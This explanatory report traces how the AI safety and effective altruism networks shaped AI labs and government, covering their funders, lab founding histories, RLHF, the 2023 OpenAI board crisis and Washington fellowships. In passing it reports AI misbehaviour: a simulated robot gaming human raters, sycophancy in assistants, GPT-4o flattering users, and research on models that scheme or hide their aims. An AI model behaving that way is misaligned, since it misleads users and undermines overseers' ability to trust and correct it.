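# How AI safety research networks reach governments and AI labs, and how their ideas become policy

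## The networks, their money and how influence is judged

The AI safety network is a loose collection of researchers, funders, institutes and advocacy groups who work on severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). They worry that people will lose control of highly capable systems or use them to cause mass harm. Members share staff, money and online forums. Since the 2000s, they have helped found AI companies, taken government jobs, drafted policy proposals and campaigned in public. Some of their ideas now appear in company rules and in law.

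People disagree about how much the network had to do with that. Supporters tend to credit it with foresight, critics describe it as a well-funded pressure group, and both have reasons to make it look powerful. To settle the question, we need to look at channels, the routes by which people, texts, money or public pressure carry an idea from the network to someone who can act on it. Examples include a researcher who takes a job in a ministry and a report from which a legislator's aide borrows a definition.

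### Where the network came from

The oldest part of the network formed online among readers of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has argued for about two decades that an AI far more intelligent than people could kill everyone. In 2000 he founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and in 2009 he started LessWrong, a forum for essays on reasoning and AI. Its readers came to call themselves rationalists. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many prominent safety researchers say his writing, including a Harry Potter fan fiction, drew them into the field.

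Philosophers at Oxford studied the same worry. In a 2003 paper, Nick Bostrom described a "paperclip maximiser", a machine whose harmless goal of making paperclips leads it to use everything it can reach, including people, for that goal. In 2005 he founded the Future of Humanity Institute, which Oxford closed in 2024. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to readers in technology companies.

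Most of the early money and many of the recruits came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with a given amount of money and time. AFP's history of the movement, published in The Standard in October 2026, traces it to Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives far away, since distance makes no moral difference. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld left finance to start GiveWell, which measures how much good charities do per dollar. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income.

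Effective altruism (EA) expanded from malaria nets to AI through longtermism, the view that the welfare of future generations should weigh heavily in what people do now. If the future could hold many billions of lives, even a tiny cut in the probability of extinction has enormous expected value, so a movement that ranks causes by expected value will fund efforts to reduce that risk. Rationalists had already identified AI as a possible cause of extinction. The two movements share many members and ideas, though many effective altruists work on poverty or farm animals, and many people in AI safety reject the EA label.

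The Future of Life Institute, which a group around the physicist Max Tegmark founded in 2014, brought concern about AI safety to mainstream AI researchers. Its January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico produced an open letter on safe and beneficial AI that over 8,000 people signed. A second meeting, at Asilomar in California in 2017, led to a set of principles that several thousand researchers signed. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) cites both events as examples of experts setting the terms of a debate before governments joined it.

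### Two meanings of "safety"

Other researchers had been studying the harms of computer systems for years without using the network's vocabulary. They looked at hiring software that marks down women and face recognition that leads police to arrest the wrong man. Their field, usually called AI ethics, traces such failures to the institutions that build and buy the systems, while the safety network more often traces them to a badly specified objective in the system itself.

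Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), tried to measure how separate the two fields are. They collected 6,442 safety or ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, labelled each by its keywords, and mapped co-authorship. About 83% of collaborations were between authors in the same field, and 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the fields. The labels are coarse, however, and 51% of authors with at least two papers fell into a mixed category, which fits poorly with the idea of two isolated groups. Roytburg and Miller also excluded preprints and forum posts, where much of the safety network publishes.

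The two sides also have a real disagreement. Ethics researchers make what Roytburg and Miller call the distraction argument, that talk of extinction draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI systems already hurt. Engineers on the safety side complain that they can rarely work out from demands for "justice" or "inclusion" what to change in a model. The distraction argument is strongest if the supply of attention and money is fixed. The two causes compete less if alarm about catastrophe brings in donors and legislators who would otherwise have ignored AI.

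The word "safety" in a law is not evidence that the network put it there, because both sides use the word. Wang (2024) compared two American texts in *Contesting AI Safety*. In the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, safety means preventing harm, including discrimination, in ordinary use. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 was mainly about mass casualties and very large financial losses, so a model could satisfy one text and fail the other.

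### People and money

The newest head count, from a forum post titled *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, is about 1,100 full-time equivalents, of whom 600 do technical research and 500 do other work such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 400. These numbers are rough, because the author looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work and then made what the post calls an intuitive guess for each organisation. One commenter noted that past estimates had always been revised upward and suspected that the current one was too low by 50 to 100%. The later count also covers more organisations, so the increase from 400 to 1,100 reflects both real growth and better counting. The growth rates fitted to the new data are lower than that increase suggests, at about 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for the rest.

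Funding has grown much faster. The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, known until late 2025 as Open Philanthropy, which mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the organisation reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (the training and recruitment of new researchers). It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026 and committed $352 million in August alone, more than in all of 2025. Commitments may be paid out over several years, so yearly spending is probably lower, and these categories may not include every grant for policy work.

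The couple's interest in AI goes back about a decade. Forbes India's *Change agents* records an early gift of $1 million to the Future of Life Institute and, in 2017, $30 million from their foundation to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Global health has received the largest share of the more than $4 billion they have given in total, and AI a smaller one. Other donors now also give through Coefficient Giving, and its *2025 Letter from the CEO* puts their contribution at over $200 million for the year, across all causes.

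No public source totals funding for the whole field, so each funder's share can't be stated exactly. Even the figures for Coefficient conflict. Transformer counted a little over $205 million for groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, while Coefficient's own totals for 2024 and 2025 come to $519 million. Unpublished grants probably explain part of the gap. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* relies on Coefficient's public grants, and its compiler could not say how much the others add.

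The other funders are smaller. Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) names Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, alongside Moskovitz, as a backer of research on whether advanced AI could threaten humanity. A fund that began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism gives individuals and new projects between $5,000 and $200,000. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the research group FAR.AI announced commitments from funders including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn finances. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, a non-profit that investigated a breach by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, runs on a single Coefficient grant of $36 million.

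Dependence on one rich source has hurt the network before. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried set up the FTX Future Fund to pay for longtermist projects, and it dissolved within the year when his exchange collapsed. The next large source may be the staff of Anthropic, whose seven co-founders have all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued that pledge at $37.8 billion early in 2026, nearly ten times everything Coefficient had ever given. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the figure rose to $112 billion after the company went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, although many employees cannot sell or give most of their shares until the following spring. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety rather than to poverty or medicine.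 If a large part does, groups that want to constrain AI companies will get their funding from the success of one of those companies.

### How the network makes and spreads knowledge

The closest outside study of the network is *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska and three colleagues at Princeton. They began in 2022. Ahmed said in an interview for Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that they wanted to find out who did AI safety work and started by looking at the FTX Future Fund. They then described the community's "epistemic culture", the habits by which a group decides what counts as knowledge.

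The abstract, which Princeton's centre for technology policy (CITP) also published, names four sites where this culture forms: online community-building, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Community-building happens through web forums and career advice. Ahmed described recruits from computer science, mathematics, physics and philosophy who read the same blogs and the same few books before they looked for jobs. Forecasting turns a speculative future into dates and probabilities that others can quote. Authors often post the research papers online without peer review, and the prize competitions pay newcomers to work on the community's questions.

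Ahmed and her colleagues conclude that the members have a lasting voice in the world's discussion of AI because they are spread through technology companies, universities and policy organisations. The network has also built its own foundations, think tanks and polling organisations, and it passes their results to journalists and policymakers. In the interview, Ahmed made a point that many critics leave out, which is that this does not distort those institutions, in her view, because other interests have long used them in the same way.

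The study first appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. According to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, the issue's editors argued that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what computer scientists can say in print. A sympathetic observer might have described the same forums and prizes more favorably. The larger limit for this report is that Ahmed and her colleagues asked how the community sustains itself. They show that its members are present where people discuss and make policy, but they do not follow any one decision to see whether that presence changed it.

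Transformer, a publication on AI policy that names Coefficient Giving as its main funder, has since criticised the network's closed character. Its article described researchers and grantmakers who share offices, houses and sometimes partners in a handful of cities. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, began as a project of another safety group and has hired from EA funding and recruiting organisations as well as from AI companies. The article argues that people in such a setting can mistake their friends' agreement for evidence. It cites researchers who fear that work on "scheming", in which a model hides its aims from its developers, will repeat the mistakes of the 1970s, when scientists hoping to teach apes language read too much into the animals' behaviour.

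Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. None cited an independent replication, audit or external test of its main claim, though nine openly discussed their limitations. The evidence is limited because only one person coded the papers and the sample is small enough that the statistical upper bound on the share of papers citing such a check is still 28%.

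The main arguments for separate institutions are that academia is slow and has neglected AI safety. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer that until recently most academics regarded the subject as "very fringe". Federal funding agencies have shown little interest in it, and universities cannot pay for the computing power that the largest models need. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing group Apollo Research, pointed out that even fast conferences take about three months to publish a paper, by which time companies may have released a new model. Peer review in computer science has also deteriorated, with overworked reviewers handing papers to chatbots.

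These are good reasons for building something outside the universities, but weaker reasons for doing without outside reviewers altogether. Krueger admits that colleagues avoid academic venues partly because nobody wants to bother. Insularity also directly affects influence. A tight group can agree on a proposal and get it to an official within days, but the official may stop listening if they later learn that only the group's friends had checked the claim.

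### Tools for judging influence

Political scientists were studying expert groups of this kind long before AI lobbying began, and Peter Haas gave the standard account in 1992. He defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values, beliefs about causes, standards for valid evidence and a policy aim. Climate scientists are a familiar example.

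The AI safety network has the shared beliefs and the policy aim. Its claim to recognised expertise is more doubtful, because universities only recently began to take the subject seriously and many members are funders and campaigners rather than experts. It is probably best to treat the label as a matter of degree.

When do such communities persuade? Mai'a Cross reviewed the research in 2013 and named five conditions, which Belfield applied to the AI community's activism from 2013 to 2019:

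1. The issue is uncertain and politically prominent. Belfield thought AI clearly qualified, though he expected the sense of crisis to fade.
2. The experts have access to decision-makers and understand them. AI researchers could reach senior executives and politicians, and in talks on autonomous weapons they had anticipated the positions of national delegations.
3. The field has "policy field coherence": respected numbers exist, the problem involves technical systems, and the experts' goals fit the norms of existing institutions. Data on biased software helped here. Nobody had data on the humanitarian toll of weapons that no army had yet deployed.
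4. The experts act early, or in a technical phase of the process. The 2015 open letters did this by shaping how people talked about safe and beneficial AI.
5. They are credible, and more united and certain than their rivals. Belfield judged that they were, and was least sure that this would last.

He concluded that the window of influence might be shrinking as the terms of debate hardened and the subject became more political, but was unlikely to close. The subject has become more political, as he predicted, and many in the Trump administration now treat EA as a source of exaggerated fear.

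Two cautions apply to Belfield's use of the framework. He worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, so he was judging a community he belonged to. His "AI community" is also much wider than the safety network. It includes researchers on bias and the 3,000 Google employees who signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that Google then declined to renew. He attributed that success partly to the bargaining power of workers whose skills are scarce, a kind of power think tanks don't have.

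Cross's conditions concern the experts, while John Kingdon's work on American agenda-setting, published in 1984, concerns when policy can change. Kingdon described three largely separate streams: problems that officials notice, proposals that specialists refine for years, and politics, meaning elections, public mood and changes of staff. When the three coincide, a short "policy window" opens in which change is possible, and people who have a proposal ready can attach it to a current problem. In this model, credit for a policy is divided, because whoever supplied the text may have had no part in opening the window, and without that text an official might have used somebody else's.

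Process tracing is the method for testing whether a proposal influenced a decision. The investigator follows documents, people and dates from the proposal to the decision, and checks each finding against rival explanations. A finding supports influence only if it is more likely with influence than without it, and the weight of a finding *E* is the ratio P(*E* | influence) / P(*E* | no influence). Suppose that a bill and an earlier think-tank report both call for "transparency". Nearly every bill on technology does, so the ratio is close to one and the match is almost no evidence of influence. If the bill also repeats an odd definition from the report, including its mistake, and no other document contains that definition, the ratio is very large. Some evidence is mainly useful for ruling out a route of influence. For example, an official who had not seen the report before signing the decision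 cannot have taken the idea directly from it.

Much commentary on the network treats a resemblance between its ideas and policy as evidence of influence. In May 2024, a group of US senators published a roadmap for AI policy with a section on guarding against AI risks. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, took the section as a sign of the community's political relevance. It may have been, but the senators had also watched ChatGPT spread for eighteen months and had their own reasons to mention risk.

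A claim of influence therefore holds only if the network had the idea first, in a form specific enough to recognise, if an identifiable person or text carried it to the decision-makers, and if they would probably have decided differently without it.

Archives and publication dates usually answer the first question. The second needs a citation, a meeting record, a job history or testimony, and testimony deserves less weight when it comes from someone who gains by claiming credit. The third is the hardest, because no one can rerun the decision. In her interview, Ahmed attributed the sudden fear of AI in 2023 to the public release of ChatGPT, but a few minutes later she said that these ideas would never have caught the public's attention without hundreds of millions of dollars from the network's philanthropies. Both may be true. Without the network, a government alarmed by ChatGPT might well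 have passed some rule on AI, but passed it later or used a different definition.

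## Reaching the AI labs through founders, funding and staff

The AI safety network has had closer access to AI companies than to any government. A founder needs only some investors and a few colleagues, and a researcher inside a lab can change how a model learns without a legislature's approval. ChatGPT, which alarmed governments in 2023, came from OpenAI, whose founders said they feared advanced AI, and safety researchers had helped invent the method that made it easy to use. Critics of the network, including some of its own members, think this access did more harm than good because it put talent and early money behind the systems its members feared.

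### Founders and early money

In 2010 Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman were looking for money to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the human brain can. Few investors were interested. All three had some connection to Yudkowsky, according to Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, and Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to the billionaire Peter Thiel. Thiel funded the Singularity Summit, a conference that Yudkowsky's institute helped to run. According to *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis spent a year trying to get invited to speak there because he wanted a minute with Thiel. Thiel and his firm put £1.4 million into the new company, DeepMind, and became its first major investors.

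Hassabis then made the argument about AI risk to Elon Musk over lunch at SpaceX. Musk said he wanted to colonise Mars as a refuge from dangers on Earth, and Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might follow people there. Musk hadn't thought of that, and soon invested in DeepMind. R&D World's *The DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI saga* (2026) also lists Jaan Tallinn among the early investors, though he joined only in the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of DeepMind.

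When Google and Facebook tried to buy DeepMind, the founders required that nobody use its technology for military purposes and that an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversee any AGI. Facebook offered the founders more money but refused these conditions, so they sold to Google for $650 million. They gave up money for their beliefs, which is good evidence that those beliefs affected the decision. The conditions themselves had less effect. According to Metz and colleagues, the ethics board first met on 14 August 2015, next to Musk's office at SpaceX. By then Google owned the whole company, and within months Musk had started a competitor.

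That competitor was OpenAI. In July 2015 Musk quarrelled with Google's Larry Page, who called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital minds. A few weeks later Musk dined with Sam Altman, who ran a start-up incubator, and several researchers, and they founded OpenAI as a non-profit before the end of the year. Musk had already given $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for safety research. Moskovitz and Tuna's $30 million gift to OpenAI came with a board seat for Holden Karnofsky and was a large share of the roughly $130 million that the non-profit collected in total donations. Karnofsky had been the roommate of Dario Amodei, a senior OpenAI researcher, and later married Amodei's sister Daniela, according to The Standard.

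In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and Amodei thought the deal was making the company too commercial. Five people told Metz and colleagues that he and others asked the board to remove Altman. Amodei's group left when the board refused, and about 15 of them started Anthropic in 2021. Tallinn led its first funding round of $124 million, and Moskovitz also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX later bought about $500 million of non-voting shares. In 2023 Amazon and Google agreed to invest a combined $6 billion.

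Tallinn thinks Anthropic would have existed without the network's money. He has argued that its founders could easily have raised the same amount from ordinary venture capitalists, perhaps on better terms, but preferred investors who cared less about profit. He grants that friendly investors may have helped with early recruitment. Tallinn has an interest in the answer, since critics blame him for funding the AI race, but former OpenAI staff have quickly raised money elsewhere, which supports his view. DeepMind is stronger evidence of the network's importance, because it had few other investors to ask in 2010.

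### Training and hiring

The network's presence in the labs now depends more on hiring than on founding. Many effective altruists went to work at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind because they believed AI could greatly benefit humanity or destroy it (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Several programmes train such people. The best documented is MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for twelve weeks in Berkeley or London.

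For the group that starts in January 2027, MATS offers $6,400 a month, housing, meals and up to $16,000 a month of computing power. The mentors include researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. About 2,200 people applied for some 120 places in the summer of 2026. Language models screened and scored the applications. The mentors then ranked the remaining candidates for their own projects, which gives lab employees a say in who enters the field.

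MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* reports that 631 people have taken part in MATS since late 2021 and that 75% of alumni now work in alignment, transparency or security. Their employers include the three labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and many non-profits. In an earlier notice, MATS counted more than 200 alumni at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other employers, including the UK institute, RAND and METR, but it did not give a separate figure for the labs.

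MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 and received 123 responses. Asked what the programme had done for them, 32 people named better research skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. So the fellowship appears to help partly by vouching for people, which matters in a field whose employers know each other. The respondents chose to take part and were probably more successful than alumni who didn't.

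Some MATS alumni go on to make AI models more powerful. In a correction to its 2024 survey, MATS listed three who said they worked on AI capabilities, two of them in pretraining at Anthropic. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. Three is very few, but the alumni labeled "working in AI safety" may also include people whose jobs combine safety and capabilities work.

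Researchers' careers show how closely the non-profits and labs are connected. Evan Hubinger was a fellow at Yudkowsky's institute and then moved to Anthropic. At MATS, he mentored Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, and Nina Panickssery, who joined Anthropic and now mentors newcomers. Jan Leike has worked at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

People who worked for funders have also joined the labs. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, and later that year Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy after more than six years to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's model. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution, a long document that it uses in training to describe how Claude should think and behave. The constitution credits Carlsmith with significant parts of the text. This influence is easier to trace than most because Carlsmith worked for the network's largest funder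 before he wrote part of the document.

### From a safety paper to ChatGPT

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the clearest case of a lab turning the network's research into a product. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn points, so someone has to write a formula for awarding them. This is easy for a video game but nearly impossible for a goal like "give a helpful answer". A bad formula also lets a system earn a high score by doing something nobody wanted, a failure that safety researchers had warned about.

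In 2017 Paul Christiano, Leike, Amodei and three colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, a joint project of OpenAI and DeepMind. They let people compare results instead of writing a formula. For a language model, the method works like this:

1. The developer starts with a pretrained model and usually trains it on examples of good answers that people have written.
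2. The model produces several answers to the same question, and a person chooses the better one or ranks them.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r* that predicts these choices. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). If A scores one point higher than B, the predicted chance that people prefer A is about 73%; with a lead of three points, it is about 95%.
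4. The first model then practises on new questions and adjusts itself to raise its score. The developer subtracts a penalty as its answers drift from those of the model in step 1, because otherwise it may find strange text that fools the reward model.

Christiano and his colleagues tested the idea on Atari games and simulated robots. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip, which is hard to describe in code, from about 900 comparisons that took less than an hour of a person's time. They also found that the people judging the clips could reward behavior that only looked right. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be holding the ball.

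OpenAI applied the method to language over the next few years. For InstructGPT, which it released in January 2022, about 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's answers. They preferred answers from a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. InstructGPT also invented facts less often, though it was no less biased. OpenAI used almost the same method to train ChatGPT, which it released in a chat window that November. The underlying model already contained most of the knowledge it needed, and RLHF trained it to answer questions instead of continuing the user's text.

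This record passes two of the three tests from the previous section. Earlier researchers had already trained simple agents on human ratings, but the 2017 paper made the approach work with large neural networks. The people who carried it into the product are known, since Christiano and Leike also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. It is less clear whether OpenAI would otherwise have built something different. Christiano argued in 2023 that the method had made little difference to the pace of AI, because imitating good human answers works nearly as well.

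Companies also had a commercial reason to adopt RLHF, because customers preferred the results. Christiano had wanted it to be a first step towards supervising systems whose work people can't easily check, which remains an open problem. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues found that five leading assistants all tended towards sycophancy, telling users what they wanted to hear. People were more likely to prefer an answer that matched their views, and the reward models learned this preference from them. MATS features the paper as its fellows' work. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up ratings.

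Developers now use RLHF alongside other training methods. Anthropic and others use AI judges that apply written principles, and for mathematics and programming, developers rely heavily on rewards that software can check, such as whether code passes its tests. Human preferences still shape a model's tone, its helpfulness and which requests it refuses. The adoption of RLHF shows that an idea from the network can spread through the industry when it also improves the product, but it is weak evidence of how companies would treat ideas that cost them money.

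### The power of a board seat

OpenAI's founders had tried to prepare for that conflict. When the lab created a for-profit company in 2019, the non-profit's board kept control of it. Investors had no vote, and the directors' duty was to humanity rather than to shareholders. By November 2023, two of the board's six members had ties to the network. Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University think tank, had previously been at Open Philanthropy, and Tasha McCauley had served on the board of an effective altruist charity.

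On 17 November, Toner, McCauley, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, dismissed Altman. They said only that he had not been consistently candid with them. Within three days, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave. The board reportedly asked Amodei to replace Altman and merge OpenAI with Anthropic, but he declined. Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal, and only D'Angelo, of the four directors who had removed him, stayed on the board.

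Altman's dismissal was at best partly an attempt by effective altruists to stop dangerous research, though people on both sides have described it that way. Sutskever, who was not an effective altruist, had compiled memos accusing Altman of a pattern of lying, including about internal safety protocols. Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. A law firm that reviewed the events for the new board found that a breakdown in trust had caused the dismissal, not worries about product safety or the pace of development.

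The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but not enough power to make the dismissal last. Microsoft supplied the computers that OpenAI needed and could hire its staff. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at more than $80 billion, and they had good reason to fear that the sale would collapse without Altman. The directors had no lasting successor ready and barely explained their decision, which gave the staff little reason to side with them. A better-prepared board might have won, and this is the only such crisis we can learn from. Still, a director who depends on the chief executive for information and on an outside company for computing power has much less control than the organisation chart suggests.

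*The People Who Are Building AI Don't Know What They Are Doing*, The Wire's review of Sebastian Mallaby's book on Hassabis, lists OpenAI's non-profit board among failed governance experiments. OpenAI changed the arrangement in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still appoints the main company's directors but owns only about 26% of it, and investors hold ordinary shares.

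Anthropic chose a different design, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. They elect some of its directors and gain the right to elect a majority after Anthropic reaches certain milestones. The original five trustees included Christiano and the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism. Trustees can therefore change the board gradually, without having to dismiss a chief executive abruptly.

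Critics point out that the Trust did not make its first appointment until May 2024. They add that its early choices, a software executive and a co-founder of Netflix, were known for building companies rather than for safety work. A large enough majority of shareholders can also change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Defenders answer that its legal powers are real and that finding the right people takes time. The public has not yet seen the Trust in a conflict like OpenAI's, where the trustees' wishes clearly differ from the investors' interests.

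### Did the network speed up the race?

Some members of the network argue that it failed to control the labs and also created the race it feared. Musk helped to found OpenAI because he distrusted Google, and Amodei founded Anthropic because he distrusted OpenAI's head, Altman. Amodei's team at OpenAI also built GPT-3. Four of Anthropic's seven co-founders had co-written a January 2020 paper on scaling laws. It showed that language models improve predictably with more data, computing power and parameters, so competitors could use it as a guide to building better models.

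Those who did this work said at the time that they thought somebody else would soon build such models anyway, and that a careful lab in the lead could use its head start to make them safe. They also worried about a "hardware overhang", in which researchers wait while chips become cheaper and more plentiful, and the first lab to use them all then makes a sudden and dangerous jump. They thought gradual progress now might be safer.

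Some evidence supports the claim that others would have done it anyway. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at Toronto auctioned their tiny company after a breakthrough in image recognition. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind all bid, and Metz and colleagues put the final price at $44 million. Large companies were therefore competing for AI researchers three years before OpenAI existed. The claim is harder to judge for language models. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind GPT, in 2017, but Google did not rush to release a chatbot until after ChatGPT. The network's members probably made large language models arrive sooner. Some critics guess that they did so by at least a few years, but nobody can measure this.

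The head start brought little benefit. Amodei's group had expected OpenAI to hold GPT-3 back, but OpenAI began selling access to it within weeks. Altman later undermined the overhang argument himself by seeking enormous investments in new chip factories, which would increase the supply of hardware that was supposed to be dangerous.

Anthropic faced the same pressure. Some early supporters, reportedly including Moskovitz, understood that the company would not push the frontier of model capabilities. Employees have replied that this was never a formal commitment. In a leaked 2023 pitch to investors, the company predicted that whoever had the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch. A lab that falls behind loses the customers and investors who pay for its computers, so even sincere founders have to keep up to stay among the leaders.

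The labs have also changed the network. Their researchers choose and train its newcomers, its donors have grown rich from lab shares, and Open Philanthropy's Luke Muehlhauser sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Someone who expects to work at a lab, or to receive a grant from its shareholders, has a reason to criticise it gently. How often people soften their criticism for this reason is unknown, and the public evidence is mostly anecdotal. At least one prominent forum writer turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic partly because he feared becoming biased in its favour. Tallinn accepts that criticism of such investments is fair, but says he gives the profits to safety work and that this money matters most if AI advances quickly.

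People who defend working at the labs usually begin by arguing that if everyone who worries about catastrophe refuses to build advanced AI, the labs will hire people who care less about the danger. They think this would matter more than any delay a boycott could achieve. They can also point to Claude's constitution, RLHF, the labs' safety frameworks and their agreements with outside testers. Employees can also threaten to leave. One early Anthropic employee wrote down which events would make him quit, such as a serious violation of the company's safety framework or the abolition of the Trust without a good replacement. He also decided not to count his pay or his pledged donations as a reason to stay.

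This defence is more convincing about how models behave and how labs study them than about the pace of AI development. In September 2026, days after one of his researchers resigned with a public warning, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. A chief executive with no links to the network might never have written it, and Forlini reports that Altman also gave a loud warning. But Amodei's own company helped set the pace of the industry he was asking to show restraint, and President Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown.

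Anthropic had already put itself at a commercial disadvantage by holding back alone. It finished its first version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but kept it from the public, partly because it feared starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

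## Placing people in government

Few government officials know enough about AI to draft a technical rule or judge one a lobbyist proposes. Less than 1% of people with new AI doctorates go into government, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation written for donors. The AI safety network has responded to this shortage by training specialists and paying for them to work in Washington. A few people from its institutions have also reached senior posts.

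### How a fellowship works

The best-known programme is the Horizon Fellowship, which began in 2022. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot had been hiring staff for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank. He told the Chronicle of Philanthropy, in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), that many applicants knew the technology well but were risky to hire because they had never worked in policy. He helped set up the fellowship to get such people their first policy job.

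The process for the group that starts in 2027 appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), which reprints the call for applications:

1. Horizon selects the fellows through written questions, interviews, reference checks and a short paid work test. They need to know AI, biotechnology or a similar field, but not policy.
2. From January to March they train part-time and mostly online, learning how the federal government works and how to write a memo.
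3. The fellows decide which offices to approach, and Horizon introduces them and prepares them for interviews. The office chooses whom to take.
4. Horizon pays the salary, and the host directs the work. Junior fellows, who can go only to think tanks, earn $78,000 a year. Other fellows earn $130,000, and senior ones at least $190,000.
5. A term lasts six or twelve months, and fellows can stay for up to two years. They then look for a permanent job, often in the same office.

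The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets executive agencies borrow such people from universities, local governments and some non-profits. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), the agency certifies that the non-profit is eligible and signs a written agreement with it and the employee. The assignment can last two years and be extended by up to two more. The person remains an employee of the lending organisation throughout.

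Press reports often cite the same law for fellows in Congress. The regulations cover a few legislative bodies, such as the Library of Congress, but don't list the offices of senators and representatives, which have their own ethics rules. Under the House Ethics Committee's *House Ethics Manual* (2022), a fellowship must mainly educate the fellow, and a member may not assign work that benefits the sponsor, even indirectly. The Senate has a similar rule and also requires the fellow's supervisor to disclose who pays the fellow and how much. The House has no such disclosure requirement, according to *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress*, an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight.

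For the executive-branch route, an archived federal guide, *Assignment of a Non-federal Employee to a Federal Agency*, tells agencies not to use the 1970 law to help people change careers, and not to offer permanent posts to those on loan. Horizon exists to help people change careers, but this doesn't show that it or its hosts broke a rule. The guide is old, and a former fellow can presumably apply for an advertised job like anyone else.

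### Horizon's results and money

The Horizon Institute for Public Service had placed more than 80 fellows by 2026 and was training and placing another 35 that year, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate Accelerator Fellowship*. Hosts have included the White House, the Department of War and several Senate committees. Horizon reports that nearly all fellows find a host and that over 90% of alumni have moved into full-time policy or government jobs.

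The second figure is hard to interpret because "policy" includes think tanks and because Horizon selects people who already want this kind of career, some of whom would have found one without help. TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress, uses a stricter measure. *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 30 of the program's 130 fellows had become full-time congressional staff and five more were about to. That is roughly a quarter, but it can't be compared with Horizon's 90% because the two figures count different jobs.

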